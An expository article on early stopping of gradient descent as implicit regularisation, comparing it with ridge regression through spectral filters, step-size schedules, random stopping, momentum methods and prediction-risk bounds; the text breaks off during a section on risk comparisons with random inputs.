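# Stopping gradient descent early as a form of regularisation, from ridge regression to other descent methods

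## Training, penalties and stopping early

Early stopping means ending training before a statistical model fits its training data as closely as it could. Another way to prevent a very close fit is to add a penalty on the size of the model's parameters to the quantity that training minimises. In many settings the two methods give nearly the same answer, even though one changes how long training runs and the other changes the problem being solved. Longer training then acts like a weaker penalty. The match is exact for a few problems, holds up to constant factors for a wider class, and fails in some cases.

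### Loss, penalty and elapsed time

A model has parameters, a list of d numbers written θ, and a loss f(θ), which measures how badly the model fits the training data. The standard example is least squares. Row i of a matrix X holds the d input values of example i, a vector y holds the n outcomes, and the model predicts Xθ. The loss is half the average squared error:

f(θ) = (1/2n) ‖y − Xθ‖²

The bars stand for a norm, a measure of a vector's length. Without a subscript, they mean Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The norm ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

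Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeated small steps. The gradient ∇f(θ) collects the slopes of the loss in each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each step therefore goes the other way, beginning from a starting point θ₀ that is usually zero:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇f(θₖ)

Here η is the step size. Ten steps of size 0.01 move the parameters about as far as one step of size 0.1, so the length of training is better measured by the elapsed time t than by the number of steps. The elapsed time is the sum of the step sizes so far, which equals ηk after k steps of constant size. If η shrinks towards zero while t stays fixed, the steps merge into a smooth curve θ(t) that solves the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇f(θ). This limit is called gradient flow, and its formulas are simpler than those of gradient descent. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019), in *A Continuous-Time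 View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, bound the gap between the two for least squares. Their bound is proportional to the step size but grows exponentially with t. It overestimates the gap for long runs, since both methods converge to the same solution if the steps are small enough.

Training data contain noise, and a model with many parameters can fit the noise along with the pattern. Its error on new data then rises while its training loss is still falling, which is overfitting. Friedman and Popescu (2004), in *Gradient Directed Regularization*, trace the problem to variability: when examples are not plentiful relative to parameters, the best-fitting parameters change a great deal from one random sample to the next. Regularisation is the general name for measures that steady them. Explicit regularisation adds a penalty to the loss before minimising it:

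minimise f(θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The penalty strength λ controls how strongly the penalty pulls θ towards the starting point θ₀. With squared-error loss and θ₀ = 0, minimising the penalised loss is ridge regression. The lasso instead uses the penalty λ‖θ‖₁, which sets some coefficients to exactly zero. In implicit regularisation, the training algorithm itself favours some solutions over others, without a penalty in the loss.

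As λ falls from infinity to zero, the penalised solution moves from θ₀ to an unpenalised best fit along a curve called the regularisation path. An unpenalised training run also starts at θ₀, and the points it visits form the training path. To compare early stopping with a penalty, we ask how close the two paths are and which λ corresponds to which t. The usual matching rule is λ = 1/t.

Authors place the factor 1/2 differently, so the value of λ can differ between papers. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) leaves the factor out of the penalty, so its λ is half of the λ above. Ali and colleagues double both the loss and the penalty, which leaves λ unchanged.

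### The case of one parameter

Suppose the model has a single parameter and the loss is f(θ) = (s/2)(θ − θ̂)², where θ̂ is the best fit and s is the curvature of the loss. Gradient flow from zero moves towards θ̂ at a speed proportional to the distance left, and so

θ(t) = (1 − e^(−st)) θ̂

The penalised solution comes from setting the derivative of the loss plus penalty to zero, s(θ − θ̂) + λθ = 0, which gives

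θ = s/(s + λ) · θ̂

Stopping early and adding a penalty both give a fraction of θ̂. A run that stops early covers only part of the distance to θ̂, and a penalty pulls the solution part of the way back from it. With s = 1 and λ = 1/t, the fractions are as follows.

| Elapsed time t | Penalty strength λ | Fraction of θ̂ from stopping | Fraction of θ̂ from the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
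| 1 | 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.1 | more than 0.999 | 0.909 |

For small t, both fractions are close to st, which is one reason to match λ with 1/t. For larger t, the stopped solution is closer to the best fit than the penalised solution with λ = 1/t.

With one parameter, an exact match is always possible because both paths run along the same line from 0 to θ̂. Setting λ = s/(e^(st) − 1) makes the two solutions equal at every t, but this λ depends on the curvature s. A model with several parameters generally has a different curvature in each direction, and then no single λ makes the solutions equal in all of them. How closely they match depends on each method's spectral filter, the set of factors by which it shrinks the solution in each direction.

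### Where training ends, and what it passes on the way

Early stopping depends on which solutions training passes through, which is easy to confuse with the solution it would reach if it ran forever. That limit still matters because it is the end point of the training path, and for least squares it is completely known.

In the underdetermined case, there are fewer independent examples than parameters, and many θ fit the data perfectly. With a single example whose inputs are (1, 2) and whose outcome is 5, every θ with θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 5 fits, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). The gradient of the loss is always a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent from zero can only move along the line through zero in that direction. With step size 0.1, the iterates are (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5), (0.875, 1.75) and so on. Each step halves the remaining error, and the iterates converge to (1, 2), the shortest of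 all the solutions.

*Implicit Regularization*, Rosasco's lecture slides from a course at MIT, gives the general argument. The gradient of the least-squares loss is Xᵀ(Xθ − y)/n, a weighted sum of the rows of X. If training starts at zero, every later iterate is also a weighted sum of the rows, and so is the limit. Let θ* be a best fit of this form. Any other best fit equals θ* + v for some v with Xv = 0, so v is at right angles to every row of X and hence to θ*. By Pythagoras, ‖θ* + v‖² = ‖θ*‖² + ‖v‖², so every other best fit has a larger norm. Gradient descent from zero therefore converges to the minimum-norm solution. The only other condition is that the step size must stay below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n, or the iteration may fail to converge.

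The solution that gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. Kammerer and Nashed (1971), in *Iterative Methods for Best Approximate Solutions of Linear Integral Equations*, show that the limit is the minimum-norm solution plus whatever part of the starting point has no effect on the predictions. Gradient descent never changes that part. In the small example, a run from (2, −1) ends at (3, 1), which is longer than the minimum-norm solution (1, 2) but is the solution nearest to the starting point. The penalty to compare with training is therefore on ‖θ − θ₀‖, not ‖θ‖.

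Paik and colleagues reach the same conclusion without relying on the rows of X. They show that gradient descent on a smooth convex loss, with small enough steps, never moves further from any minimiser. If the minimisers form a flat set (a point, a line, a plane and so on), the run must therefore end at the one nearest to θ₀. If the set is not flat, their argument shows only that the run ends no further from θ₀ than twice the distance from θ₀ to the nearest minimiser.

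As λ falls to zero, the ridge solution also converges to the minimum-norm solution, so for least squares the training path and the regularisation path share both ends. The paths could still lie far apart in between, so their shared ends are limited evidence that they are similar.

Training can also produce good models before it converges to a poor one. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues study a classification problem in which the weights grow without limit while their direction settles on the maximum-margin one. They measure excess risk, the expected error on new data minus that of the best predictor in the comparison class. It vanishes when gradient descent is stopped early but goes to infinity at convergence.

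### Origins

The oldest strand of this work comes from applied mathematics. Landweber (1951), in *An Iteration Formula for Fredholm Integral Equations of the First Kind*, wanted to compute the flow of a fluid around long slender bodies such as airships and torpedoes. The task was to recover an unknown function g from a known function f = Kg, where K is an integral operator that smooths its input. Physical reasoning already supplied a good first guess, and Landweber looked for a systematic way to improve it. His formula was

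gₙ = gₙ₋₁ + K*(f − Kgₙ₋₁)

where K* plays the part of the transpose Xᵀ. This is gradient descent on the squared error with step size one, after a rescaling of the equation that keeps the step from being too large. The thesis even contains a version of the argument about rows: if the first guess has the form K*h for some function h, so does every later approximation.

Landweber also came close to the idea of stopping early. He warned that in an older method based on series, after a certain number of terms, the error might start to grow at some points. He thought the approximations could still be useful to someone who watched the errors and stopped once they became unacceptable, and he extended these remarks to his own iteration. But he was concerned with how well the approximations satisfied the equation, not with noise in the data.

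Proofs of convergence to the minimum-norm solution followed within a decade. Kammerer and Nashed credit Fridman (1956) with proving convergence for one class of integral equations, and Bialy (1959) with a more general theorem that identifies the limit and how it depends on the starting point.

Equations of this kind are typically ill-posed, meaning that a tiny error in f can produce a huge error in g. In *Theory and Methods Related to the Singular-Function Expansion and Landweber's Iteration* (1974), Strand studied how the iteration responds to each of the components into which K splits the problem, and gave a way to shape that response by inserting an extra operator into Landweber's formula. Ali and colleagues cite this paper as the early source in applied mathematics for stopping the iteration early. In image reconstruction, the comparison with penalties was explicit by 1990, when *Equivalence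 of regularization and truncated iteration* treated quadratic penalties and stopped iterations as two ways of stabilising the same ill-conditioned equations.

Neural network researchers arrived at early stopping by experiment. In *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets* (1989), Morgan and Bourlard trained small networks to sort 64 noisy points into 16 classes, then tested them on a copy of the points with fresh noise. In one set of runs, their largest network, with 128 hidden units, classified 40.5% of the test points correctly after 5,000 passes through the data, but only 28.1% after 10,000. Meanwhile, its accuracy on the training points rose from 47.2% to 91.1%.

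Morgan and Bourlard also trained networks to recognise phonemes in recorded German speech. After every pass through the training data, they checked performance on separate sentences and stopped when it no longer improved. With this rule, the number of hidden units mattered surprisingly little, as increasing it from 20 to 200 lowered the test score only from 62.7% to 59.6%. Using the test sentences to decide when to stop could have inflated the scores, but they found no significant difference in a further experiment with a third set of data kept separate. Their results show that stopping early can prevent overfitting, but do not compare it with a penalty.

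Friedman and Popescu made that comparison for linear models in 2004, and Ali and colleagues count them among the first to make the link explicit. In their simplest example, two predictors have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and the least-squares coefficients are (2, 1). They drew the paths of gradient descent, ridge regression and the lasso from the origin to the least-squares fit. Gradient descent and ridge regression gave nearly identical coefficients along most of their paths and differed slightly towards the unregularised end, while the lasso followed a quite different path.

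In the example, gradient flow at t = 1 has reached about (1.32, 1.23). The points with the same coefficient sum are about (1.39, 1.16) on the ridge path and (1.78, 0.78) on the lasso path. Gradient descent and ridge regression both keep the coefficients of correlated predictors close together, gradient descent slightly more so. The lasso raises one coefficient alone until it reaches (1, 0), then brings in the other. All three paths start and end at the same points, so the resemblance between gradient descent and ridge regression concerns only the points in between.

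However, even when two paths nearly coincide as curves, a rule that matches stopping times to penalties can pair points that are some distance apart. In this example, the rule λ = 1/t pairs the stopped solution at t = 1, (1.32, 1.23), with the ridge solution at λ = 1, about (1.03, 0.94).

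## How training time acts as a penalty in least squares

In the example with two correlated predictors, gradient flow reached (1.32, 1.23) at t = 1, while the ridge solution at λ = 1 was (1.03, 0.94). We can find the source of this gap by splitting a least-squares problem into separate one-parameter problems and comparing the two methods in each.

### One problem for each direction

The matrix XᵀX/n describes how much the inputs vary and how they vary together. We can choose its d eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d to be orthogonal and of length one. Their eigenvalues s₁, …, s_d are never negative. The eigenvalue sᵢ is both the curvature of the loss along vᵢ and the average squared component of the inputs in that direction. In a steep direction (large s), a small change in θ alters the predictions a lot, so the data determine that component of θ precisely. A little noise in the outcomes can move the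 best fit a long way in a flat direction (small s).

Let θ̂ be the minimum-norm least-squares solution. Since Xᵀy = XᵀXθ̂, gradient flow follows

dθ/dt = Xᵀ(y − Xθ)/n = (XᵀX/n)(θ̂ − θ)

Write aᵢ for the component of θ along vᵢ and âᵢ for the component of θ̂. Taking the component of both sides along vᵢ leaves

daᵢ/dt = sᵢ(âᵢ − aᵢ)

No other component appears in this equation, so each one evolves independently, and the ridge problem splits in the same way. The one-parameter formulas therefore apply in every direction, with spectral filter 1 − e^(−st) for gradient flow and s/(s + λ) for ridge regression. Both filters rise from 0 in completely flat directions towards 1 in very steep ones, so both methods shrink the poorly determined components most.

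For the two correlated predictors, the eigendirections are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with curvatures 1.9 and 0.1. At t = 1, gradient flow has covered 85% of the distance to the least-squares solution along (1, 1) and 9.5% along (1, −1). Ridge regression with λ = 1 covers 66% and 9.1%, so almost all of the difference between the two methods is along (1, 1), the steeper direction.

### How far apart the filters are

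For a given t, a single λ makes the two filters equal in every direction only if all the nonzero curvatures are equal, as they are for uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. In a direction with curvature s > 0, the filters match exactly when λ = s/(e^(st) − 1). This value falls as s grows, so directions with different curvatures need different values of λ.

The table compares the filters at t = 2 and λ = 0.5. Its last column shows, for each direction, the penalty strength that would make the filters match exactly.

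| Curvature s | Fraction from gradient flow | Fraction from ridge | λ for an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.889 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.865 | 0.667 | 0.157 |
| 0.1 | 0.181 | 0.167 | 0.452 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.495 |

Under the rule λ = 1/t, both filters depend only on the product x = st, and the gap between them is

(1 − e^(−x)) − x/(1 + x) = 1/(1 + x) − e^(−x)

The gap is never negative, because e^x is at least 1 + x, so gradient flow never shrinks a component more than ridge regression does under this rule. The gap reaches its maximum of about 0.20 near x = 2.5, where (1 + x)² = e^x. This limit holds for every data set and every stopping time. Ali and colleagues also show that the fraction from gradient flow is at most 1.2985 times the fraction from ridge. Squaring 1.2985 gives the factor of 1.69 in their comparison of the two methods' errors.

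The rule λ = 1/t also has a simple interpretation in terms of steps. With λ = 1/t and a start at zero, the condition ∇f(θ) + λθ = 0 for the ridge solution becomes

θ = −t∇f(θ)

The ridge solution is a single gradient step of size t, except that the gradient is taken at the end of the step instead of the beginning. Numerical analysts call this an implicit Euler step. Ridge regression approximates the whole training run by one long step, and the approximation is good in directions where st is small, because the gradient changes little along the way.

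Using λ = 0.53/t instead halves the largest gap between the two fractions, to about 0.10, but it makes the ridge fraction almost twice the gradient flow fraction in very flat directions. Of the rules λ = c/t, only c = 1 makes the ratio of the two fractions tend to one in flat directions.

### An exact match with a penalty that differs by direction

If the penalty may differ by direction, the match becomes exact. Let Q_t be the matrix with the same eigenvectors as XᵀX/n and with eigenvalues

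q(s) = s/(e^(st) − 1)

Ali and colleagues prove that gradient flow at time t is the unique solution of

minimise f(θ) + ½ θᵀQ_tθ

The proof treats each direction separately. A penalty of strength q(s) shrinks the component to a fraction s/(s + q(s)) of its least-squares value, and this fraction equals 1 − e^(−st).

In flat directions, q(s) is close to 1/t − s/2, which tends to 1/t as s goes to zero. In steep directions it is close to se^(−st), which is tiny once st is large. Early stopping therefore barely shrinks well-determined components, whereas ridge regression applies the same λ to every component. For the correlated predictors at t = 1, the exact penalty is 0.33 along (1, 1) and 0.95 along (1, −1).

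Early stopping also has a Bayesian interpretation, because a quadratic penalty corresponds to a normal prior on the parameters. Ali and colleagues note that, if the outcomes have normal noise with variance σ², the stopped solution is the Bayes estimate for a normal prior with covariance (σ²/n)Q_t⁻¹. The prior variance in a direction with curvature s is proportional to (e^(st) − 1)/s, which grows almost exponentially with s. Someone who held this prior would expect the largest coefficients in the directions where the inputs happen to vary most.

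Any method that shrinks each component to a fraction g between 0 and 1 solves a problem of this kind, with penalty strength s(1 − g)/g. The existence of an exact penalty is therefore weaker evidence of a link than it may seem. The form of q(s), which stays near 1/t wherever st is small, is particular to early stopping. The matrix Q_t also depends on the inputs, so nobody can write down the penalty before seeing X.

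Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, tried to recover this penalty from trained models. The gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel at a minimum of their sum, so a stopped solution should satisfy −∇f(θ) = Qθ, which they used to estimate Q. They generated regression data with 1,000 examples and 10 independent inputs, and stopped gradient descent after 500 steps. Q is a symmetric 10 × 10 matrix with 55 unknown entries, but one run supplies only 10 equations, so they combined runs on ten separate data sets. The estimate agreed with the matrix that Ali and colleagues' formula predicts. With so many examples and so few inputs, the curvatures all lie roughly between 0.8 and 1.2, so the experiment tests the formula only over a narrow range.

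They also fitted a diagonal matrix to a single run. It differed from the theoretical matrix, yet minimising the loss with the penalty it defines reproduced the stopped weights exactly. Ten free numbers can generally satisfy ten equations, so reproducing one set of weights is not enough to identify the penalty.

### Finite steps and learning-rate schedules

Gradient descent with a constant step size η multiplies the remaining distance in each direction by 1 − ηs at every step. After k steps, the fraction covered is

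1 − (1 − ηs)^k

Ali and colleagues prove that the exact match also holds for gradient descent with finite steps. If the step size η is below 1 divided by the largest curvature, the penalty strength after k steps in a direction with curvature s is s/((1 − ηs)^(−k) − 1). As η shrinks with t = ηk held fixed, (1 − ηs)^k tends to e^(−st), and the formula approaches the one for gradient flow.

Gradient descent gets slightly further than gradient flow in the same time, because 1 − ηs is smaller than e^(−ηs). Ten steps of size 0.2 cover 0.893 of the distance in a direction with s = 1, compared with 0.865 for gradient flow at t = 2. The exact penalty is therefore weaker, 0.120 instead of 0.157.

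For small steps, the difference between the two fractions is about

½ηs²t · e^(−st)

For a given number of steps k, this difference is largest where st = 2, at about 0.27/k. It therefore shrinks as training continues, whereas the general bound that Ali and colleagues cite keeps growing. In the example with η = 0.2 and t = 2, if the largest curvature is 4, the general bound allows an error of almost 300 times the length of the initial gradient. The actual error is less than 0.04 times that length.

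Finite steps also have a regularising effect. David Barrett and Benoit Dherin showed that gradient descent follows the gradient flow of f + (η/4)‖∇f‖² more closely than the gradient flow of f. Rudoler and colleagues used this result as another test case for their method. In least squares, the extra term raises the curvature from s to s + ηs²/2, which accounts for the difference calculated above.

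In practice, the step size often changes during training. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, give the filter for any sequence of step sizes η₁, …, η_k. The fraction of the distance that remains in a direction is the product

p = (1 − η₁s)(1 − η₂s)⋯(1 − η_k s)

The order of the factors does not matter, so running the same step sizes in reverse gives the same final solution. For small steps, p is close to e^(−st), where the elapsed time t is the sum of the step sizes. Two schedules of small steps with the same t therefore regularise to nearly the same degree, and any difference depends mainly on the sum of the squared step sizes.

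Sonthalia and colleagues also find closed formulas for several common schedules, including polynomial, linear and exponential decay and repeating cycles, but not for the cosine schedule. If the i-th step has size η/i, elapsed time grows like η times the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling the elapsed time requires roughly squaring the number of steps. If the i-th step has size η/i², the elapsed time never exceeds about 1.64η. Training therefore stalls before reaching the least-squares solution, which has much the same effect as stopping early.

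For any schedule, the stopped solution solves a penalised problem with strength sp/(1 − p) in each direction, provided p is not 1 where s is positive. Large steps can make this strength negative. For example, a single step with ηs = 1.5 overshoots to 1.5 times the least-squares value, which corresponds to a penalty of −s/3. Sonthalia and colleagues connect this case with earlier work on ridge regression, where the best λ is sometimes negative.

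They prove a partial converse as well. One gradient step from zero lands exactly on the ridge solution if each eigendirection has its own step size, 1/(s + λ). Gradient flow could do the same with a separate stopping time for each direction:

t(s) = (1/s) ln(1 + s/λ)

For λ = 0.5, training would have to stop at time 0.55 where s = 4, at 1.10 where s = 1 and at 1.98 where s = 0.01. Sonthalia and colleagues use these separate stopping times to compare early stopping with ridge regression and do not propose them as a practical method.

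### Ridge regression as an average over stopping times

A single stopping time for all directions can also produce the ridge solution, if that time is random and we average over many runs. Suppose that training stops in each short interval dt with probability λdt, however long it has already run. The stopping time T then has an exponential distribution with density λe^(−λt) and mean 1/λ. In a direction with curvature s, the average fraction covered is

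∫₀^∞ λe^(−λt) (1 − e^(−st)) dt = 1 − λ/(s + λ) = s/(s + λ)

This is the ridge filter, and it holds for every s at once. The whole ridge solution is therefore a weighted average of the training path:

θ_ridge(λ) = ∫₀^∞ λe^(−λt) θ(t) dt

The identity gives a second reason for the rule λ = 1/t, since 1/λ is the average stopping time. It also explains why ridge regression shrinks more than gradient flow stopped at that average. Progress towards the least-squares solution slows down over time, so stopping earlier than average loses more progress than stopping later by the same amount gains. In a direction with s = 4, gradient flow is practically finished by t = 2. But with λ = 0.5, about 12% of runs stop before t = 0.25, when they have covered less than 63% of the distance.

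One long training run is therefore enough to compute the ridge solution at every λ, because changing λ changes only the weights in the average.

The same argument works for finite steps. If training stops with probability p before each step, the average of the final parameters is exactly the ridge solution with

λ = p/((1 − p)η)

provided that the steps are small enough for gradient descent to converge. This λ is again 1 divided by the average elapsed time.

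Jolakoski (2026), in *Ridge Regression from Poisson Resetting*, credits the continuous-time identity to a 2022 note by Ryan Tibshirani and gives it a new interpretation. Instead of stopping at random, training runs forever, but at random moments the parameters jump back to zero. If the jumps occur at a constant rate r, the average parameters m follow

dm/dt = −∇f(m) − rm

The average m follows gradient flow on the loss plus a ridge penalty with λ = r, so it converges to the ridge solution. The two views agree because, in the long run, the time since the latest jump has an exponential distribution with mean 1/r. If the jumps return to another point θ₀, m converges to the ridge solution with a penalty on ‖θ − θ₀‖.

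No other distribution of stopping times has this property. To produce the ridge filter in every direction, T would have to satisfy

E[e^(−sT)] = λ/(s + λ) for every s > 0

The left-hand side is the Laplace transform of the distribution of T, and different distributions have different transforms. Jolakoski proves the corresponding result for resets, that only exponentially distributed intervals between them reproduce ridge regression at every curvature. But any one data set has only finitely many curvatures, so another distribution could match ridge regression on that data set.

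Resets at regular intervals of length τ show what happens otherwise. At a random moment, the time since the latest reset is equally likely to be anything from 0 to τ, so the average parameters are the plain average of the training path over that period. The filter becomes

1 − (1 − e^(−sτ))/(sτ)

With τ = 4, the average time is again 2, and the fractions for the four curvatures in the table are 0.938, 0.755, 0.176 and 0.020. The first three lie between those of ridge regression and gradient flow, and the last matches both to three decimals. In Jolakoski's simulations, which placed the useful signal mainly in steep directions, this filter gave about 3% lower test error than ridge regression, and discarding the flat directions lowered the error further.

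The identity holds on average, but a single run can end far from the ridge solution. With λ = 0.5 and s = 1, the fraction covered by a randomly stopped run has mean 0.667 and standard deviation 0.30. Jolakoski shows that this variation can only increase the expected error, so computing the ridge solution directly is better than using random resets.

### Momentum methods

Many training methods add momentum: each update also carries over part of the previous movement. The heavy-ball method, due to Polyak, uses

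θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇f(θₖ) + β(θₖ − θₖ₋₁)

where β controls how much of the movement carries over. Nesterov's method is similar, but it first moves ahead by the momentum term and then computes the gradient at the new point. Its β rises towards 1 during training.

In a flat direction, the gradient barely changes for a long time, so gradient descent moves by the same amount at every step and the distance covered is proportional to k. Under Nesterov's method, the movement per step keeps growing and the distance is proportional to k², so the matching penalty falls like 1/k² instead of 1/k. This requires a momentum coefficient β close to 1. With a fixed β, the movement per step levels off at 1/(1 − β) times that of gradient descent, and the matching penalty is roughly (1 − β)/(ηk). A fixed β of 0.9 therefore acts like a tenfold increase in elapsed time, but the penalty still falls only like 1/k.

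Pagliana and Rosasco (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Accelerated Methods in Hilbert Spaces*, make precise how the matching ridge penalty λ scales with the number of steps k. After k steps, the fraction of the distance that remains in a direction of curvature s is a polynomial in s of degree at most k, equal to 1 at s = 0. For gradient descent, the polynomial is (1 − ηs)^k and the natural match is λ proportional to 1/k. For Nesterov's method and a version of heavy ball with changing coefficients, it is λ proportional to 1/k². No faster rate is possible for polynomials that stay between −1 and 1 over the range of curvatures, because a classical inequality of Markov shows that their slope at zero can grow no faster than k².

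Momentum speeds up the fitting of noise as well as signal. In the basic setting that Pagliana and Rosasco analyse, the best stopping point comes after about √n steps for gradient descent and about n^(1/4) steps for the accelerated methods. The guaranteed accuracy is of the same order for both, so momentum's only advantage in this setting is that it saves computation.

The filters also differ in how completely they fit steep directions. Pagliana and Rosasco measure this by the qualification, the largest power q for which the remaining fraction is at most a constant times (λ/s)^q. Gradient descent has infinite qualification because its remaining fraction falls exponentially. Ridge regression leaves a fraction λ/(s + λ), so its qualification is 1. In the version of heavy ball they study, the user sets the qualification through a parameter. For Nesterov's method, they prove that the qualification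 is at least 1/2 but leave open whether it is higher.

Sheng and Ali (2022), in *Accelerated Gradient Flow*, study momentum in the limit of small steps. Nesterov's method then follows a second-order equation:

d²θ/dt² + (3/t) dθ/dt = −∇f(θ)

In this equation, t stands for √η · k, so t² plays the part that elapsed time plays for gradient descent. The equation again splits into eigendirections, and its filter is

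1 − 2J₁(t√s)/(t√s)

where J₁ is a Bessel function, a wave whose height slowly decays. Because of the wave, a component can overshoot its least-squares value, by up to 13%, and then swing back and forth around it. Neither ridge regression nor gradient flow ever overshoots.

Sheng and Ali match this method with ridge regression by the rule λ = 1/t². When t²s is small, the method's filter is close to t²s/8, but the ridge filter under their rule is close to t²s, so matching the two in flat directions requires λ = 8/t² instead. With λ = 0.5 and t = 4, the fractions for the four curvatures in the table are 0.941, 1.033, 0.187 and 0.020. The last two are close to the ridge values of 0.167 and 0.020. In the steeper directions, the method shrinks more at s = 4 than at s = 1, whereas ridge shrinks less. Under the rule λ = 8/t², the largest gap between the filters is about 0.39, nearly twice the largest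 gap for gradient flow.

The missing factor of 8 also affects a bound that Sheng and Ali prove. Under λ = 1/t², the expected squared distance between the accelerated and ridge solutions is at most 0.7657 times the expected squared length of the ridge solution. The constant is essentially (7/8)², the value that the mismatch in flat directions produces. This bound is weak because a vector of zeros would satisfy the same inequality with a constant of 1.

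For heavy ball, Sheng and Ali set the friction according to the smallest curvature μ, which must be positive. The equation is

d²θ/dt² + 2√μ dθ/dt = −∇f(θ)

The remaining fraction in each direction is e^(−√μ·t) times a combination of a sine and a cosine, so the components again oscillate, but the oscillations decay exponentially. The corresponding bound on the distance to ridge regression has a constant of 25, which is too large to show that the two solutions are close.

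In steep directions, the remaining fraction falls more slowly under Nesterov's method than under ridge regression, like (t²s)^(−3/4) instead of 1/(t²s). Gradient flow's error is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression along the whole path, but Sheng and Ali conclude from this slower decay that no such constant exists for Nesterov's method. The error under Nesterov's method can also rise and fall several times during training, so the first rise in validation error is a less reliable signal to stop than for gradient descent.

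## Prediction error of stopped training and ridge regression

Early stopping and ridge regression shrink each eigendirection by different amounts, so their prediction errors can differ. For least squares, under fairly general conditions, early stopping at a suitable time gives an error at most a constant factor larger than that of ridge regression, and on some problems the error is far smaller.

### Bias and variance

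Suppose that the outcomes follow y = Xw + ε, where w holds the true parameters and the entries of ε are independent noise with mean 0 and variance σ². Along an eigendirection with curvature s > 0, the component of the least-squares solution has mean wᵢ and variance σ²/(ns). If a method keeps a fraction g of this component, its expected squared error is

(1 − g)²wᵢ² + g²σ²/(ns)

The first term is the squared bias, the error from shrinking the signal. The second is the variance, the error from the noise that remains. Gradient flow has g = 1 − e^(−st), and ridge regression has g = s/(s + λ). As t grows or λ falls, the bias shrinks and the variance rises.

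The two correlated predictors from earlier have curvatures 1.9 and 0.1. If the true coefficients are (2, 1) and σ²/n = 0.1, the errors summed over both directions are as follows.

| Method | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow, t = 1 | 0.510 | 0.047 | 0.557 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.948 | 0.031 | 0.979 |
| Gradient flow, best t (about 4.1) | 0.222 | 0.164 | 0.386 |
| Ridge, best λ (about 0.16) | 0.216 | 0.193 | 0.409 |
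| Least squares | 0 | 1.053 | 1.053 |

Under the rule λ = 1/t, gradient flow has a much smaller error here than ridge regression, mainly because both methods shrink too much at t = 1 and ridge regression shrinks more. Most of the gap disappears when we tune each method separately. Gradient flow still has a small advantage because it can fit the steep direction almost completely while keeping only a third of the signal in the flat one. The best ridge penalty removes 8% of the signal in the steep direction.

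### The factor of 1.69

Set λ = 1/t and write x = st. Under this rule, gradient flow never shrinks a component more than ridge regression does, so it has the smaller bias in every direction. Its variance is larger, but it keeps at most 1.2985 times the ridge fraction, so its variance is at most 1.2985² = 1.6862 times as large. In each direction, therefore,

e^(−2x)wᵢ² + (1 − e^(−x))²σ²/(ns) ≤ 1.6862 · [wᵢ²/(1 + x)² + (x/(1 + x))²σ²/(ns)]

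Adding up the errors in each direction proves the main theorem of Ali and colleagues, that at every t the risk (expected squared error) of gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/t. The theorem holds for any X and w.

Gradient flow comes close to this limit only in unfavourable cases. The ratio reaches 1.69 if there is no signal and every nonzero curvature s satisfies st ≈ 1.79, but then it would be best not to train. Without noise, gradient flow always has a smaller error than ridge regression.

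The same proof covers two kinds of risk for every w. Estimation risk is the expected squared distance between the fitted and true parameters. In-sample prediction risk measures errors in predicting the noise-free outcomes at the training inputs, so it weights the parameter error in each direction by the curvature in that direction.

Out-of-sample prediction risk, the error at new inputs, is harder to analyse. The covariance matrix of new inputs generally has different eigenvectors from XᵀX/n, so errors in two directions can reinforce or cancel each other. Ali and colleagues prove that the factor of 1.69 holds only on average over w, when the components of w are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They leave open whether it holds for each fixed w.

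It can fail if new inputs differ from the training inputs, as a small example shows. Suppose the curvatures are 4 and 1, the true parameters are (5, 2), t = 1, and there is almost no noise. Ridge regression with λ = 1 leaves errors of (1, 1) in the parameters, while gradient flow leaves (0.09, 0.74). If every new input has the form (z, −z), the two ridge errors cancel in the prediction, but those of gradient flow do not. Ridge regression then predicts almost perfectly, although its parameters are further from the truth.

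When we tune both methods for the same kind of random w, the gap narrows. The best ridge penalty is λ* = σ²/(nτ²), where τ² is the variance of each component of w. If the noise and w are normal, the ridge solution at λ* is the Bayes estimate, so no other method has a lower average risk. The risks of both methods depend only on means and variances, so gradient flow cannot beat tuned ridge regression for other distributions either. For the upper limit, Ali and colleagues stop gradient flow at t = 1/λ*. In each direction, its risk divided by that of ridge regression is

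(1 + x)[e^(−2x) + (1 − e^(−x))²/x]

This ratio has a maximum of 1.2147, near x = 3.2, so the best stopped solution has between 1 and 1.22 times the risk of the best ridge solution.

The two methods were even closer in simulations. With 500 examples and 1,000 independent normal inputs, the largest ratio of their risks along the path was 1.2164 under the rule λ = 1/t, and the ratio of their minimum risks was 1.0036. When Ali and colleagues instead paired solutions of equal length, the ratio never exceeded 1.0050, and they had no theoretical explanation for this agreement. The simulated signal was spread evenly over all directions, which is the ideal case for ridge regression, so these results cannot show where early stopping does better.

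### Any signal, with random inputs

*Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026) removes the restriction to evenly spread signals. Here the training inputs are random, and new inputs come from the same distribution. The curvatures s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … are now the eigenvalues of that distribution's covariance matrix, and the number of parameters may be infinite.

The analysis assumes that the inputs, after rotation and rescaling, have independent components with light tails. The problem must also be well specified, meaning that the average outcome for a given input is a linear function of that input. The variance of the signal must be at most b times that of the noise, for some constant b.

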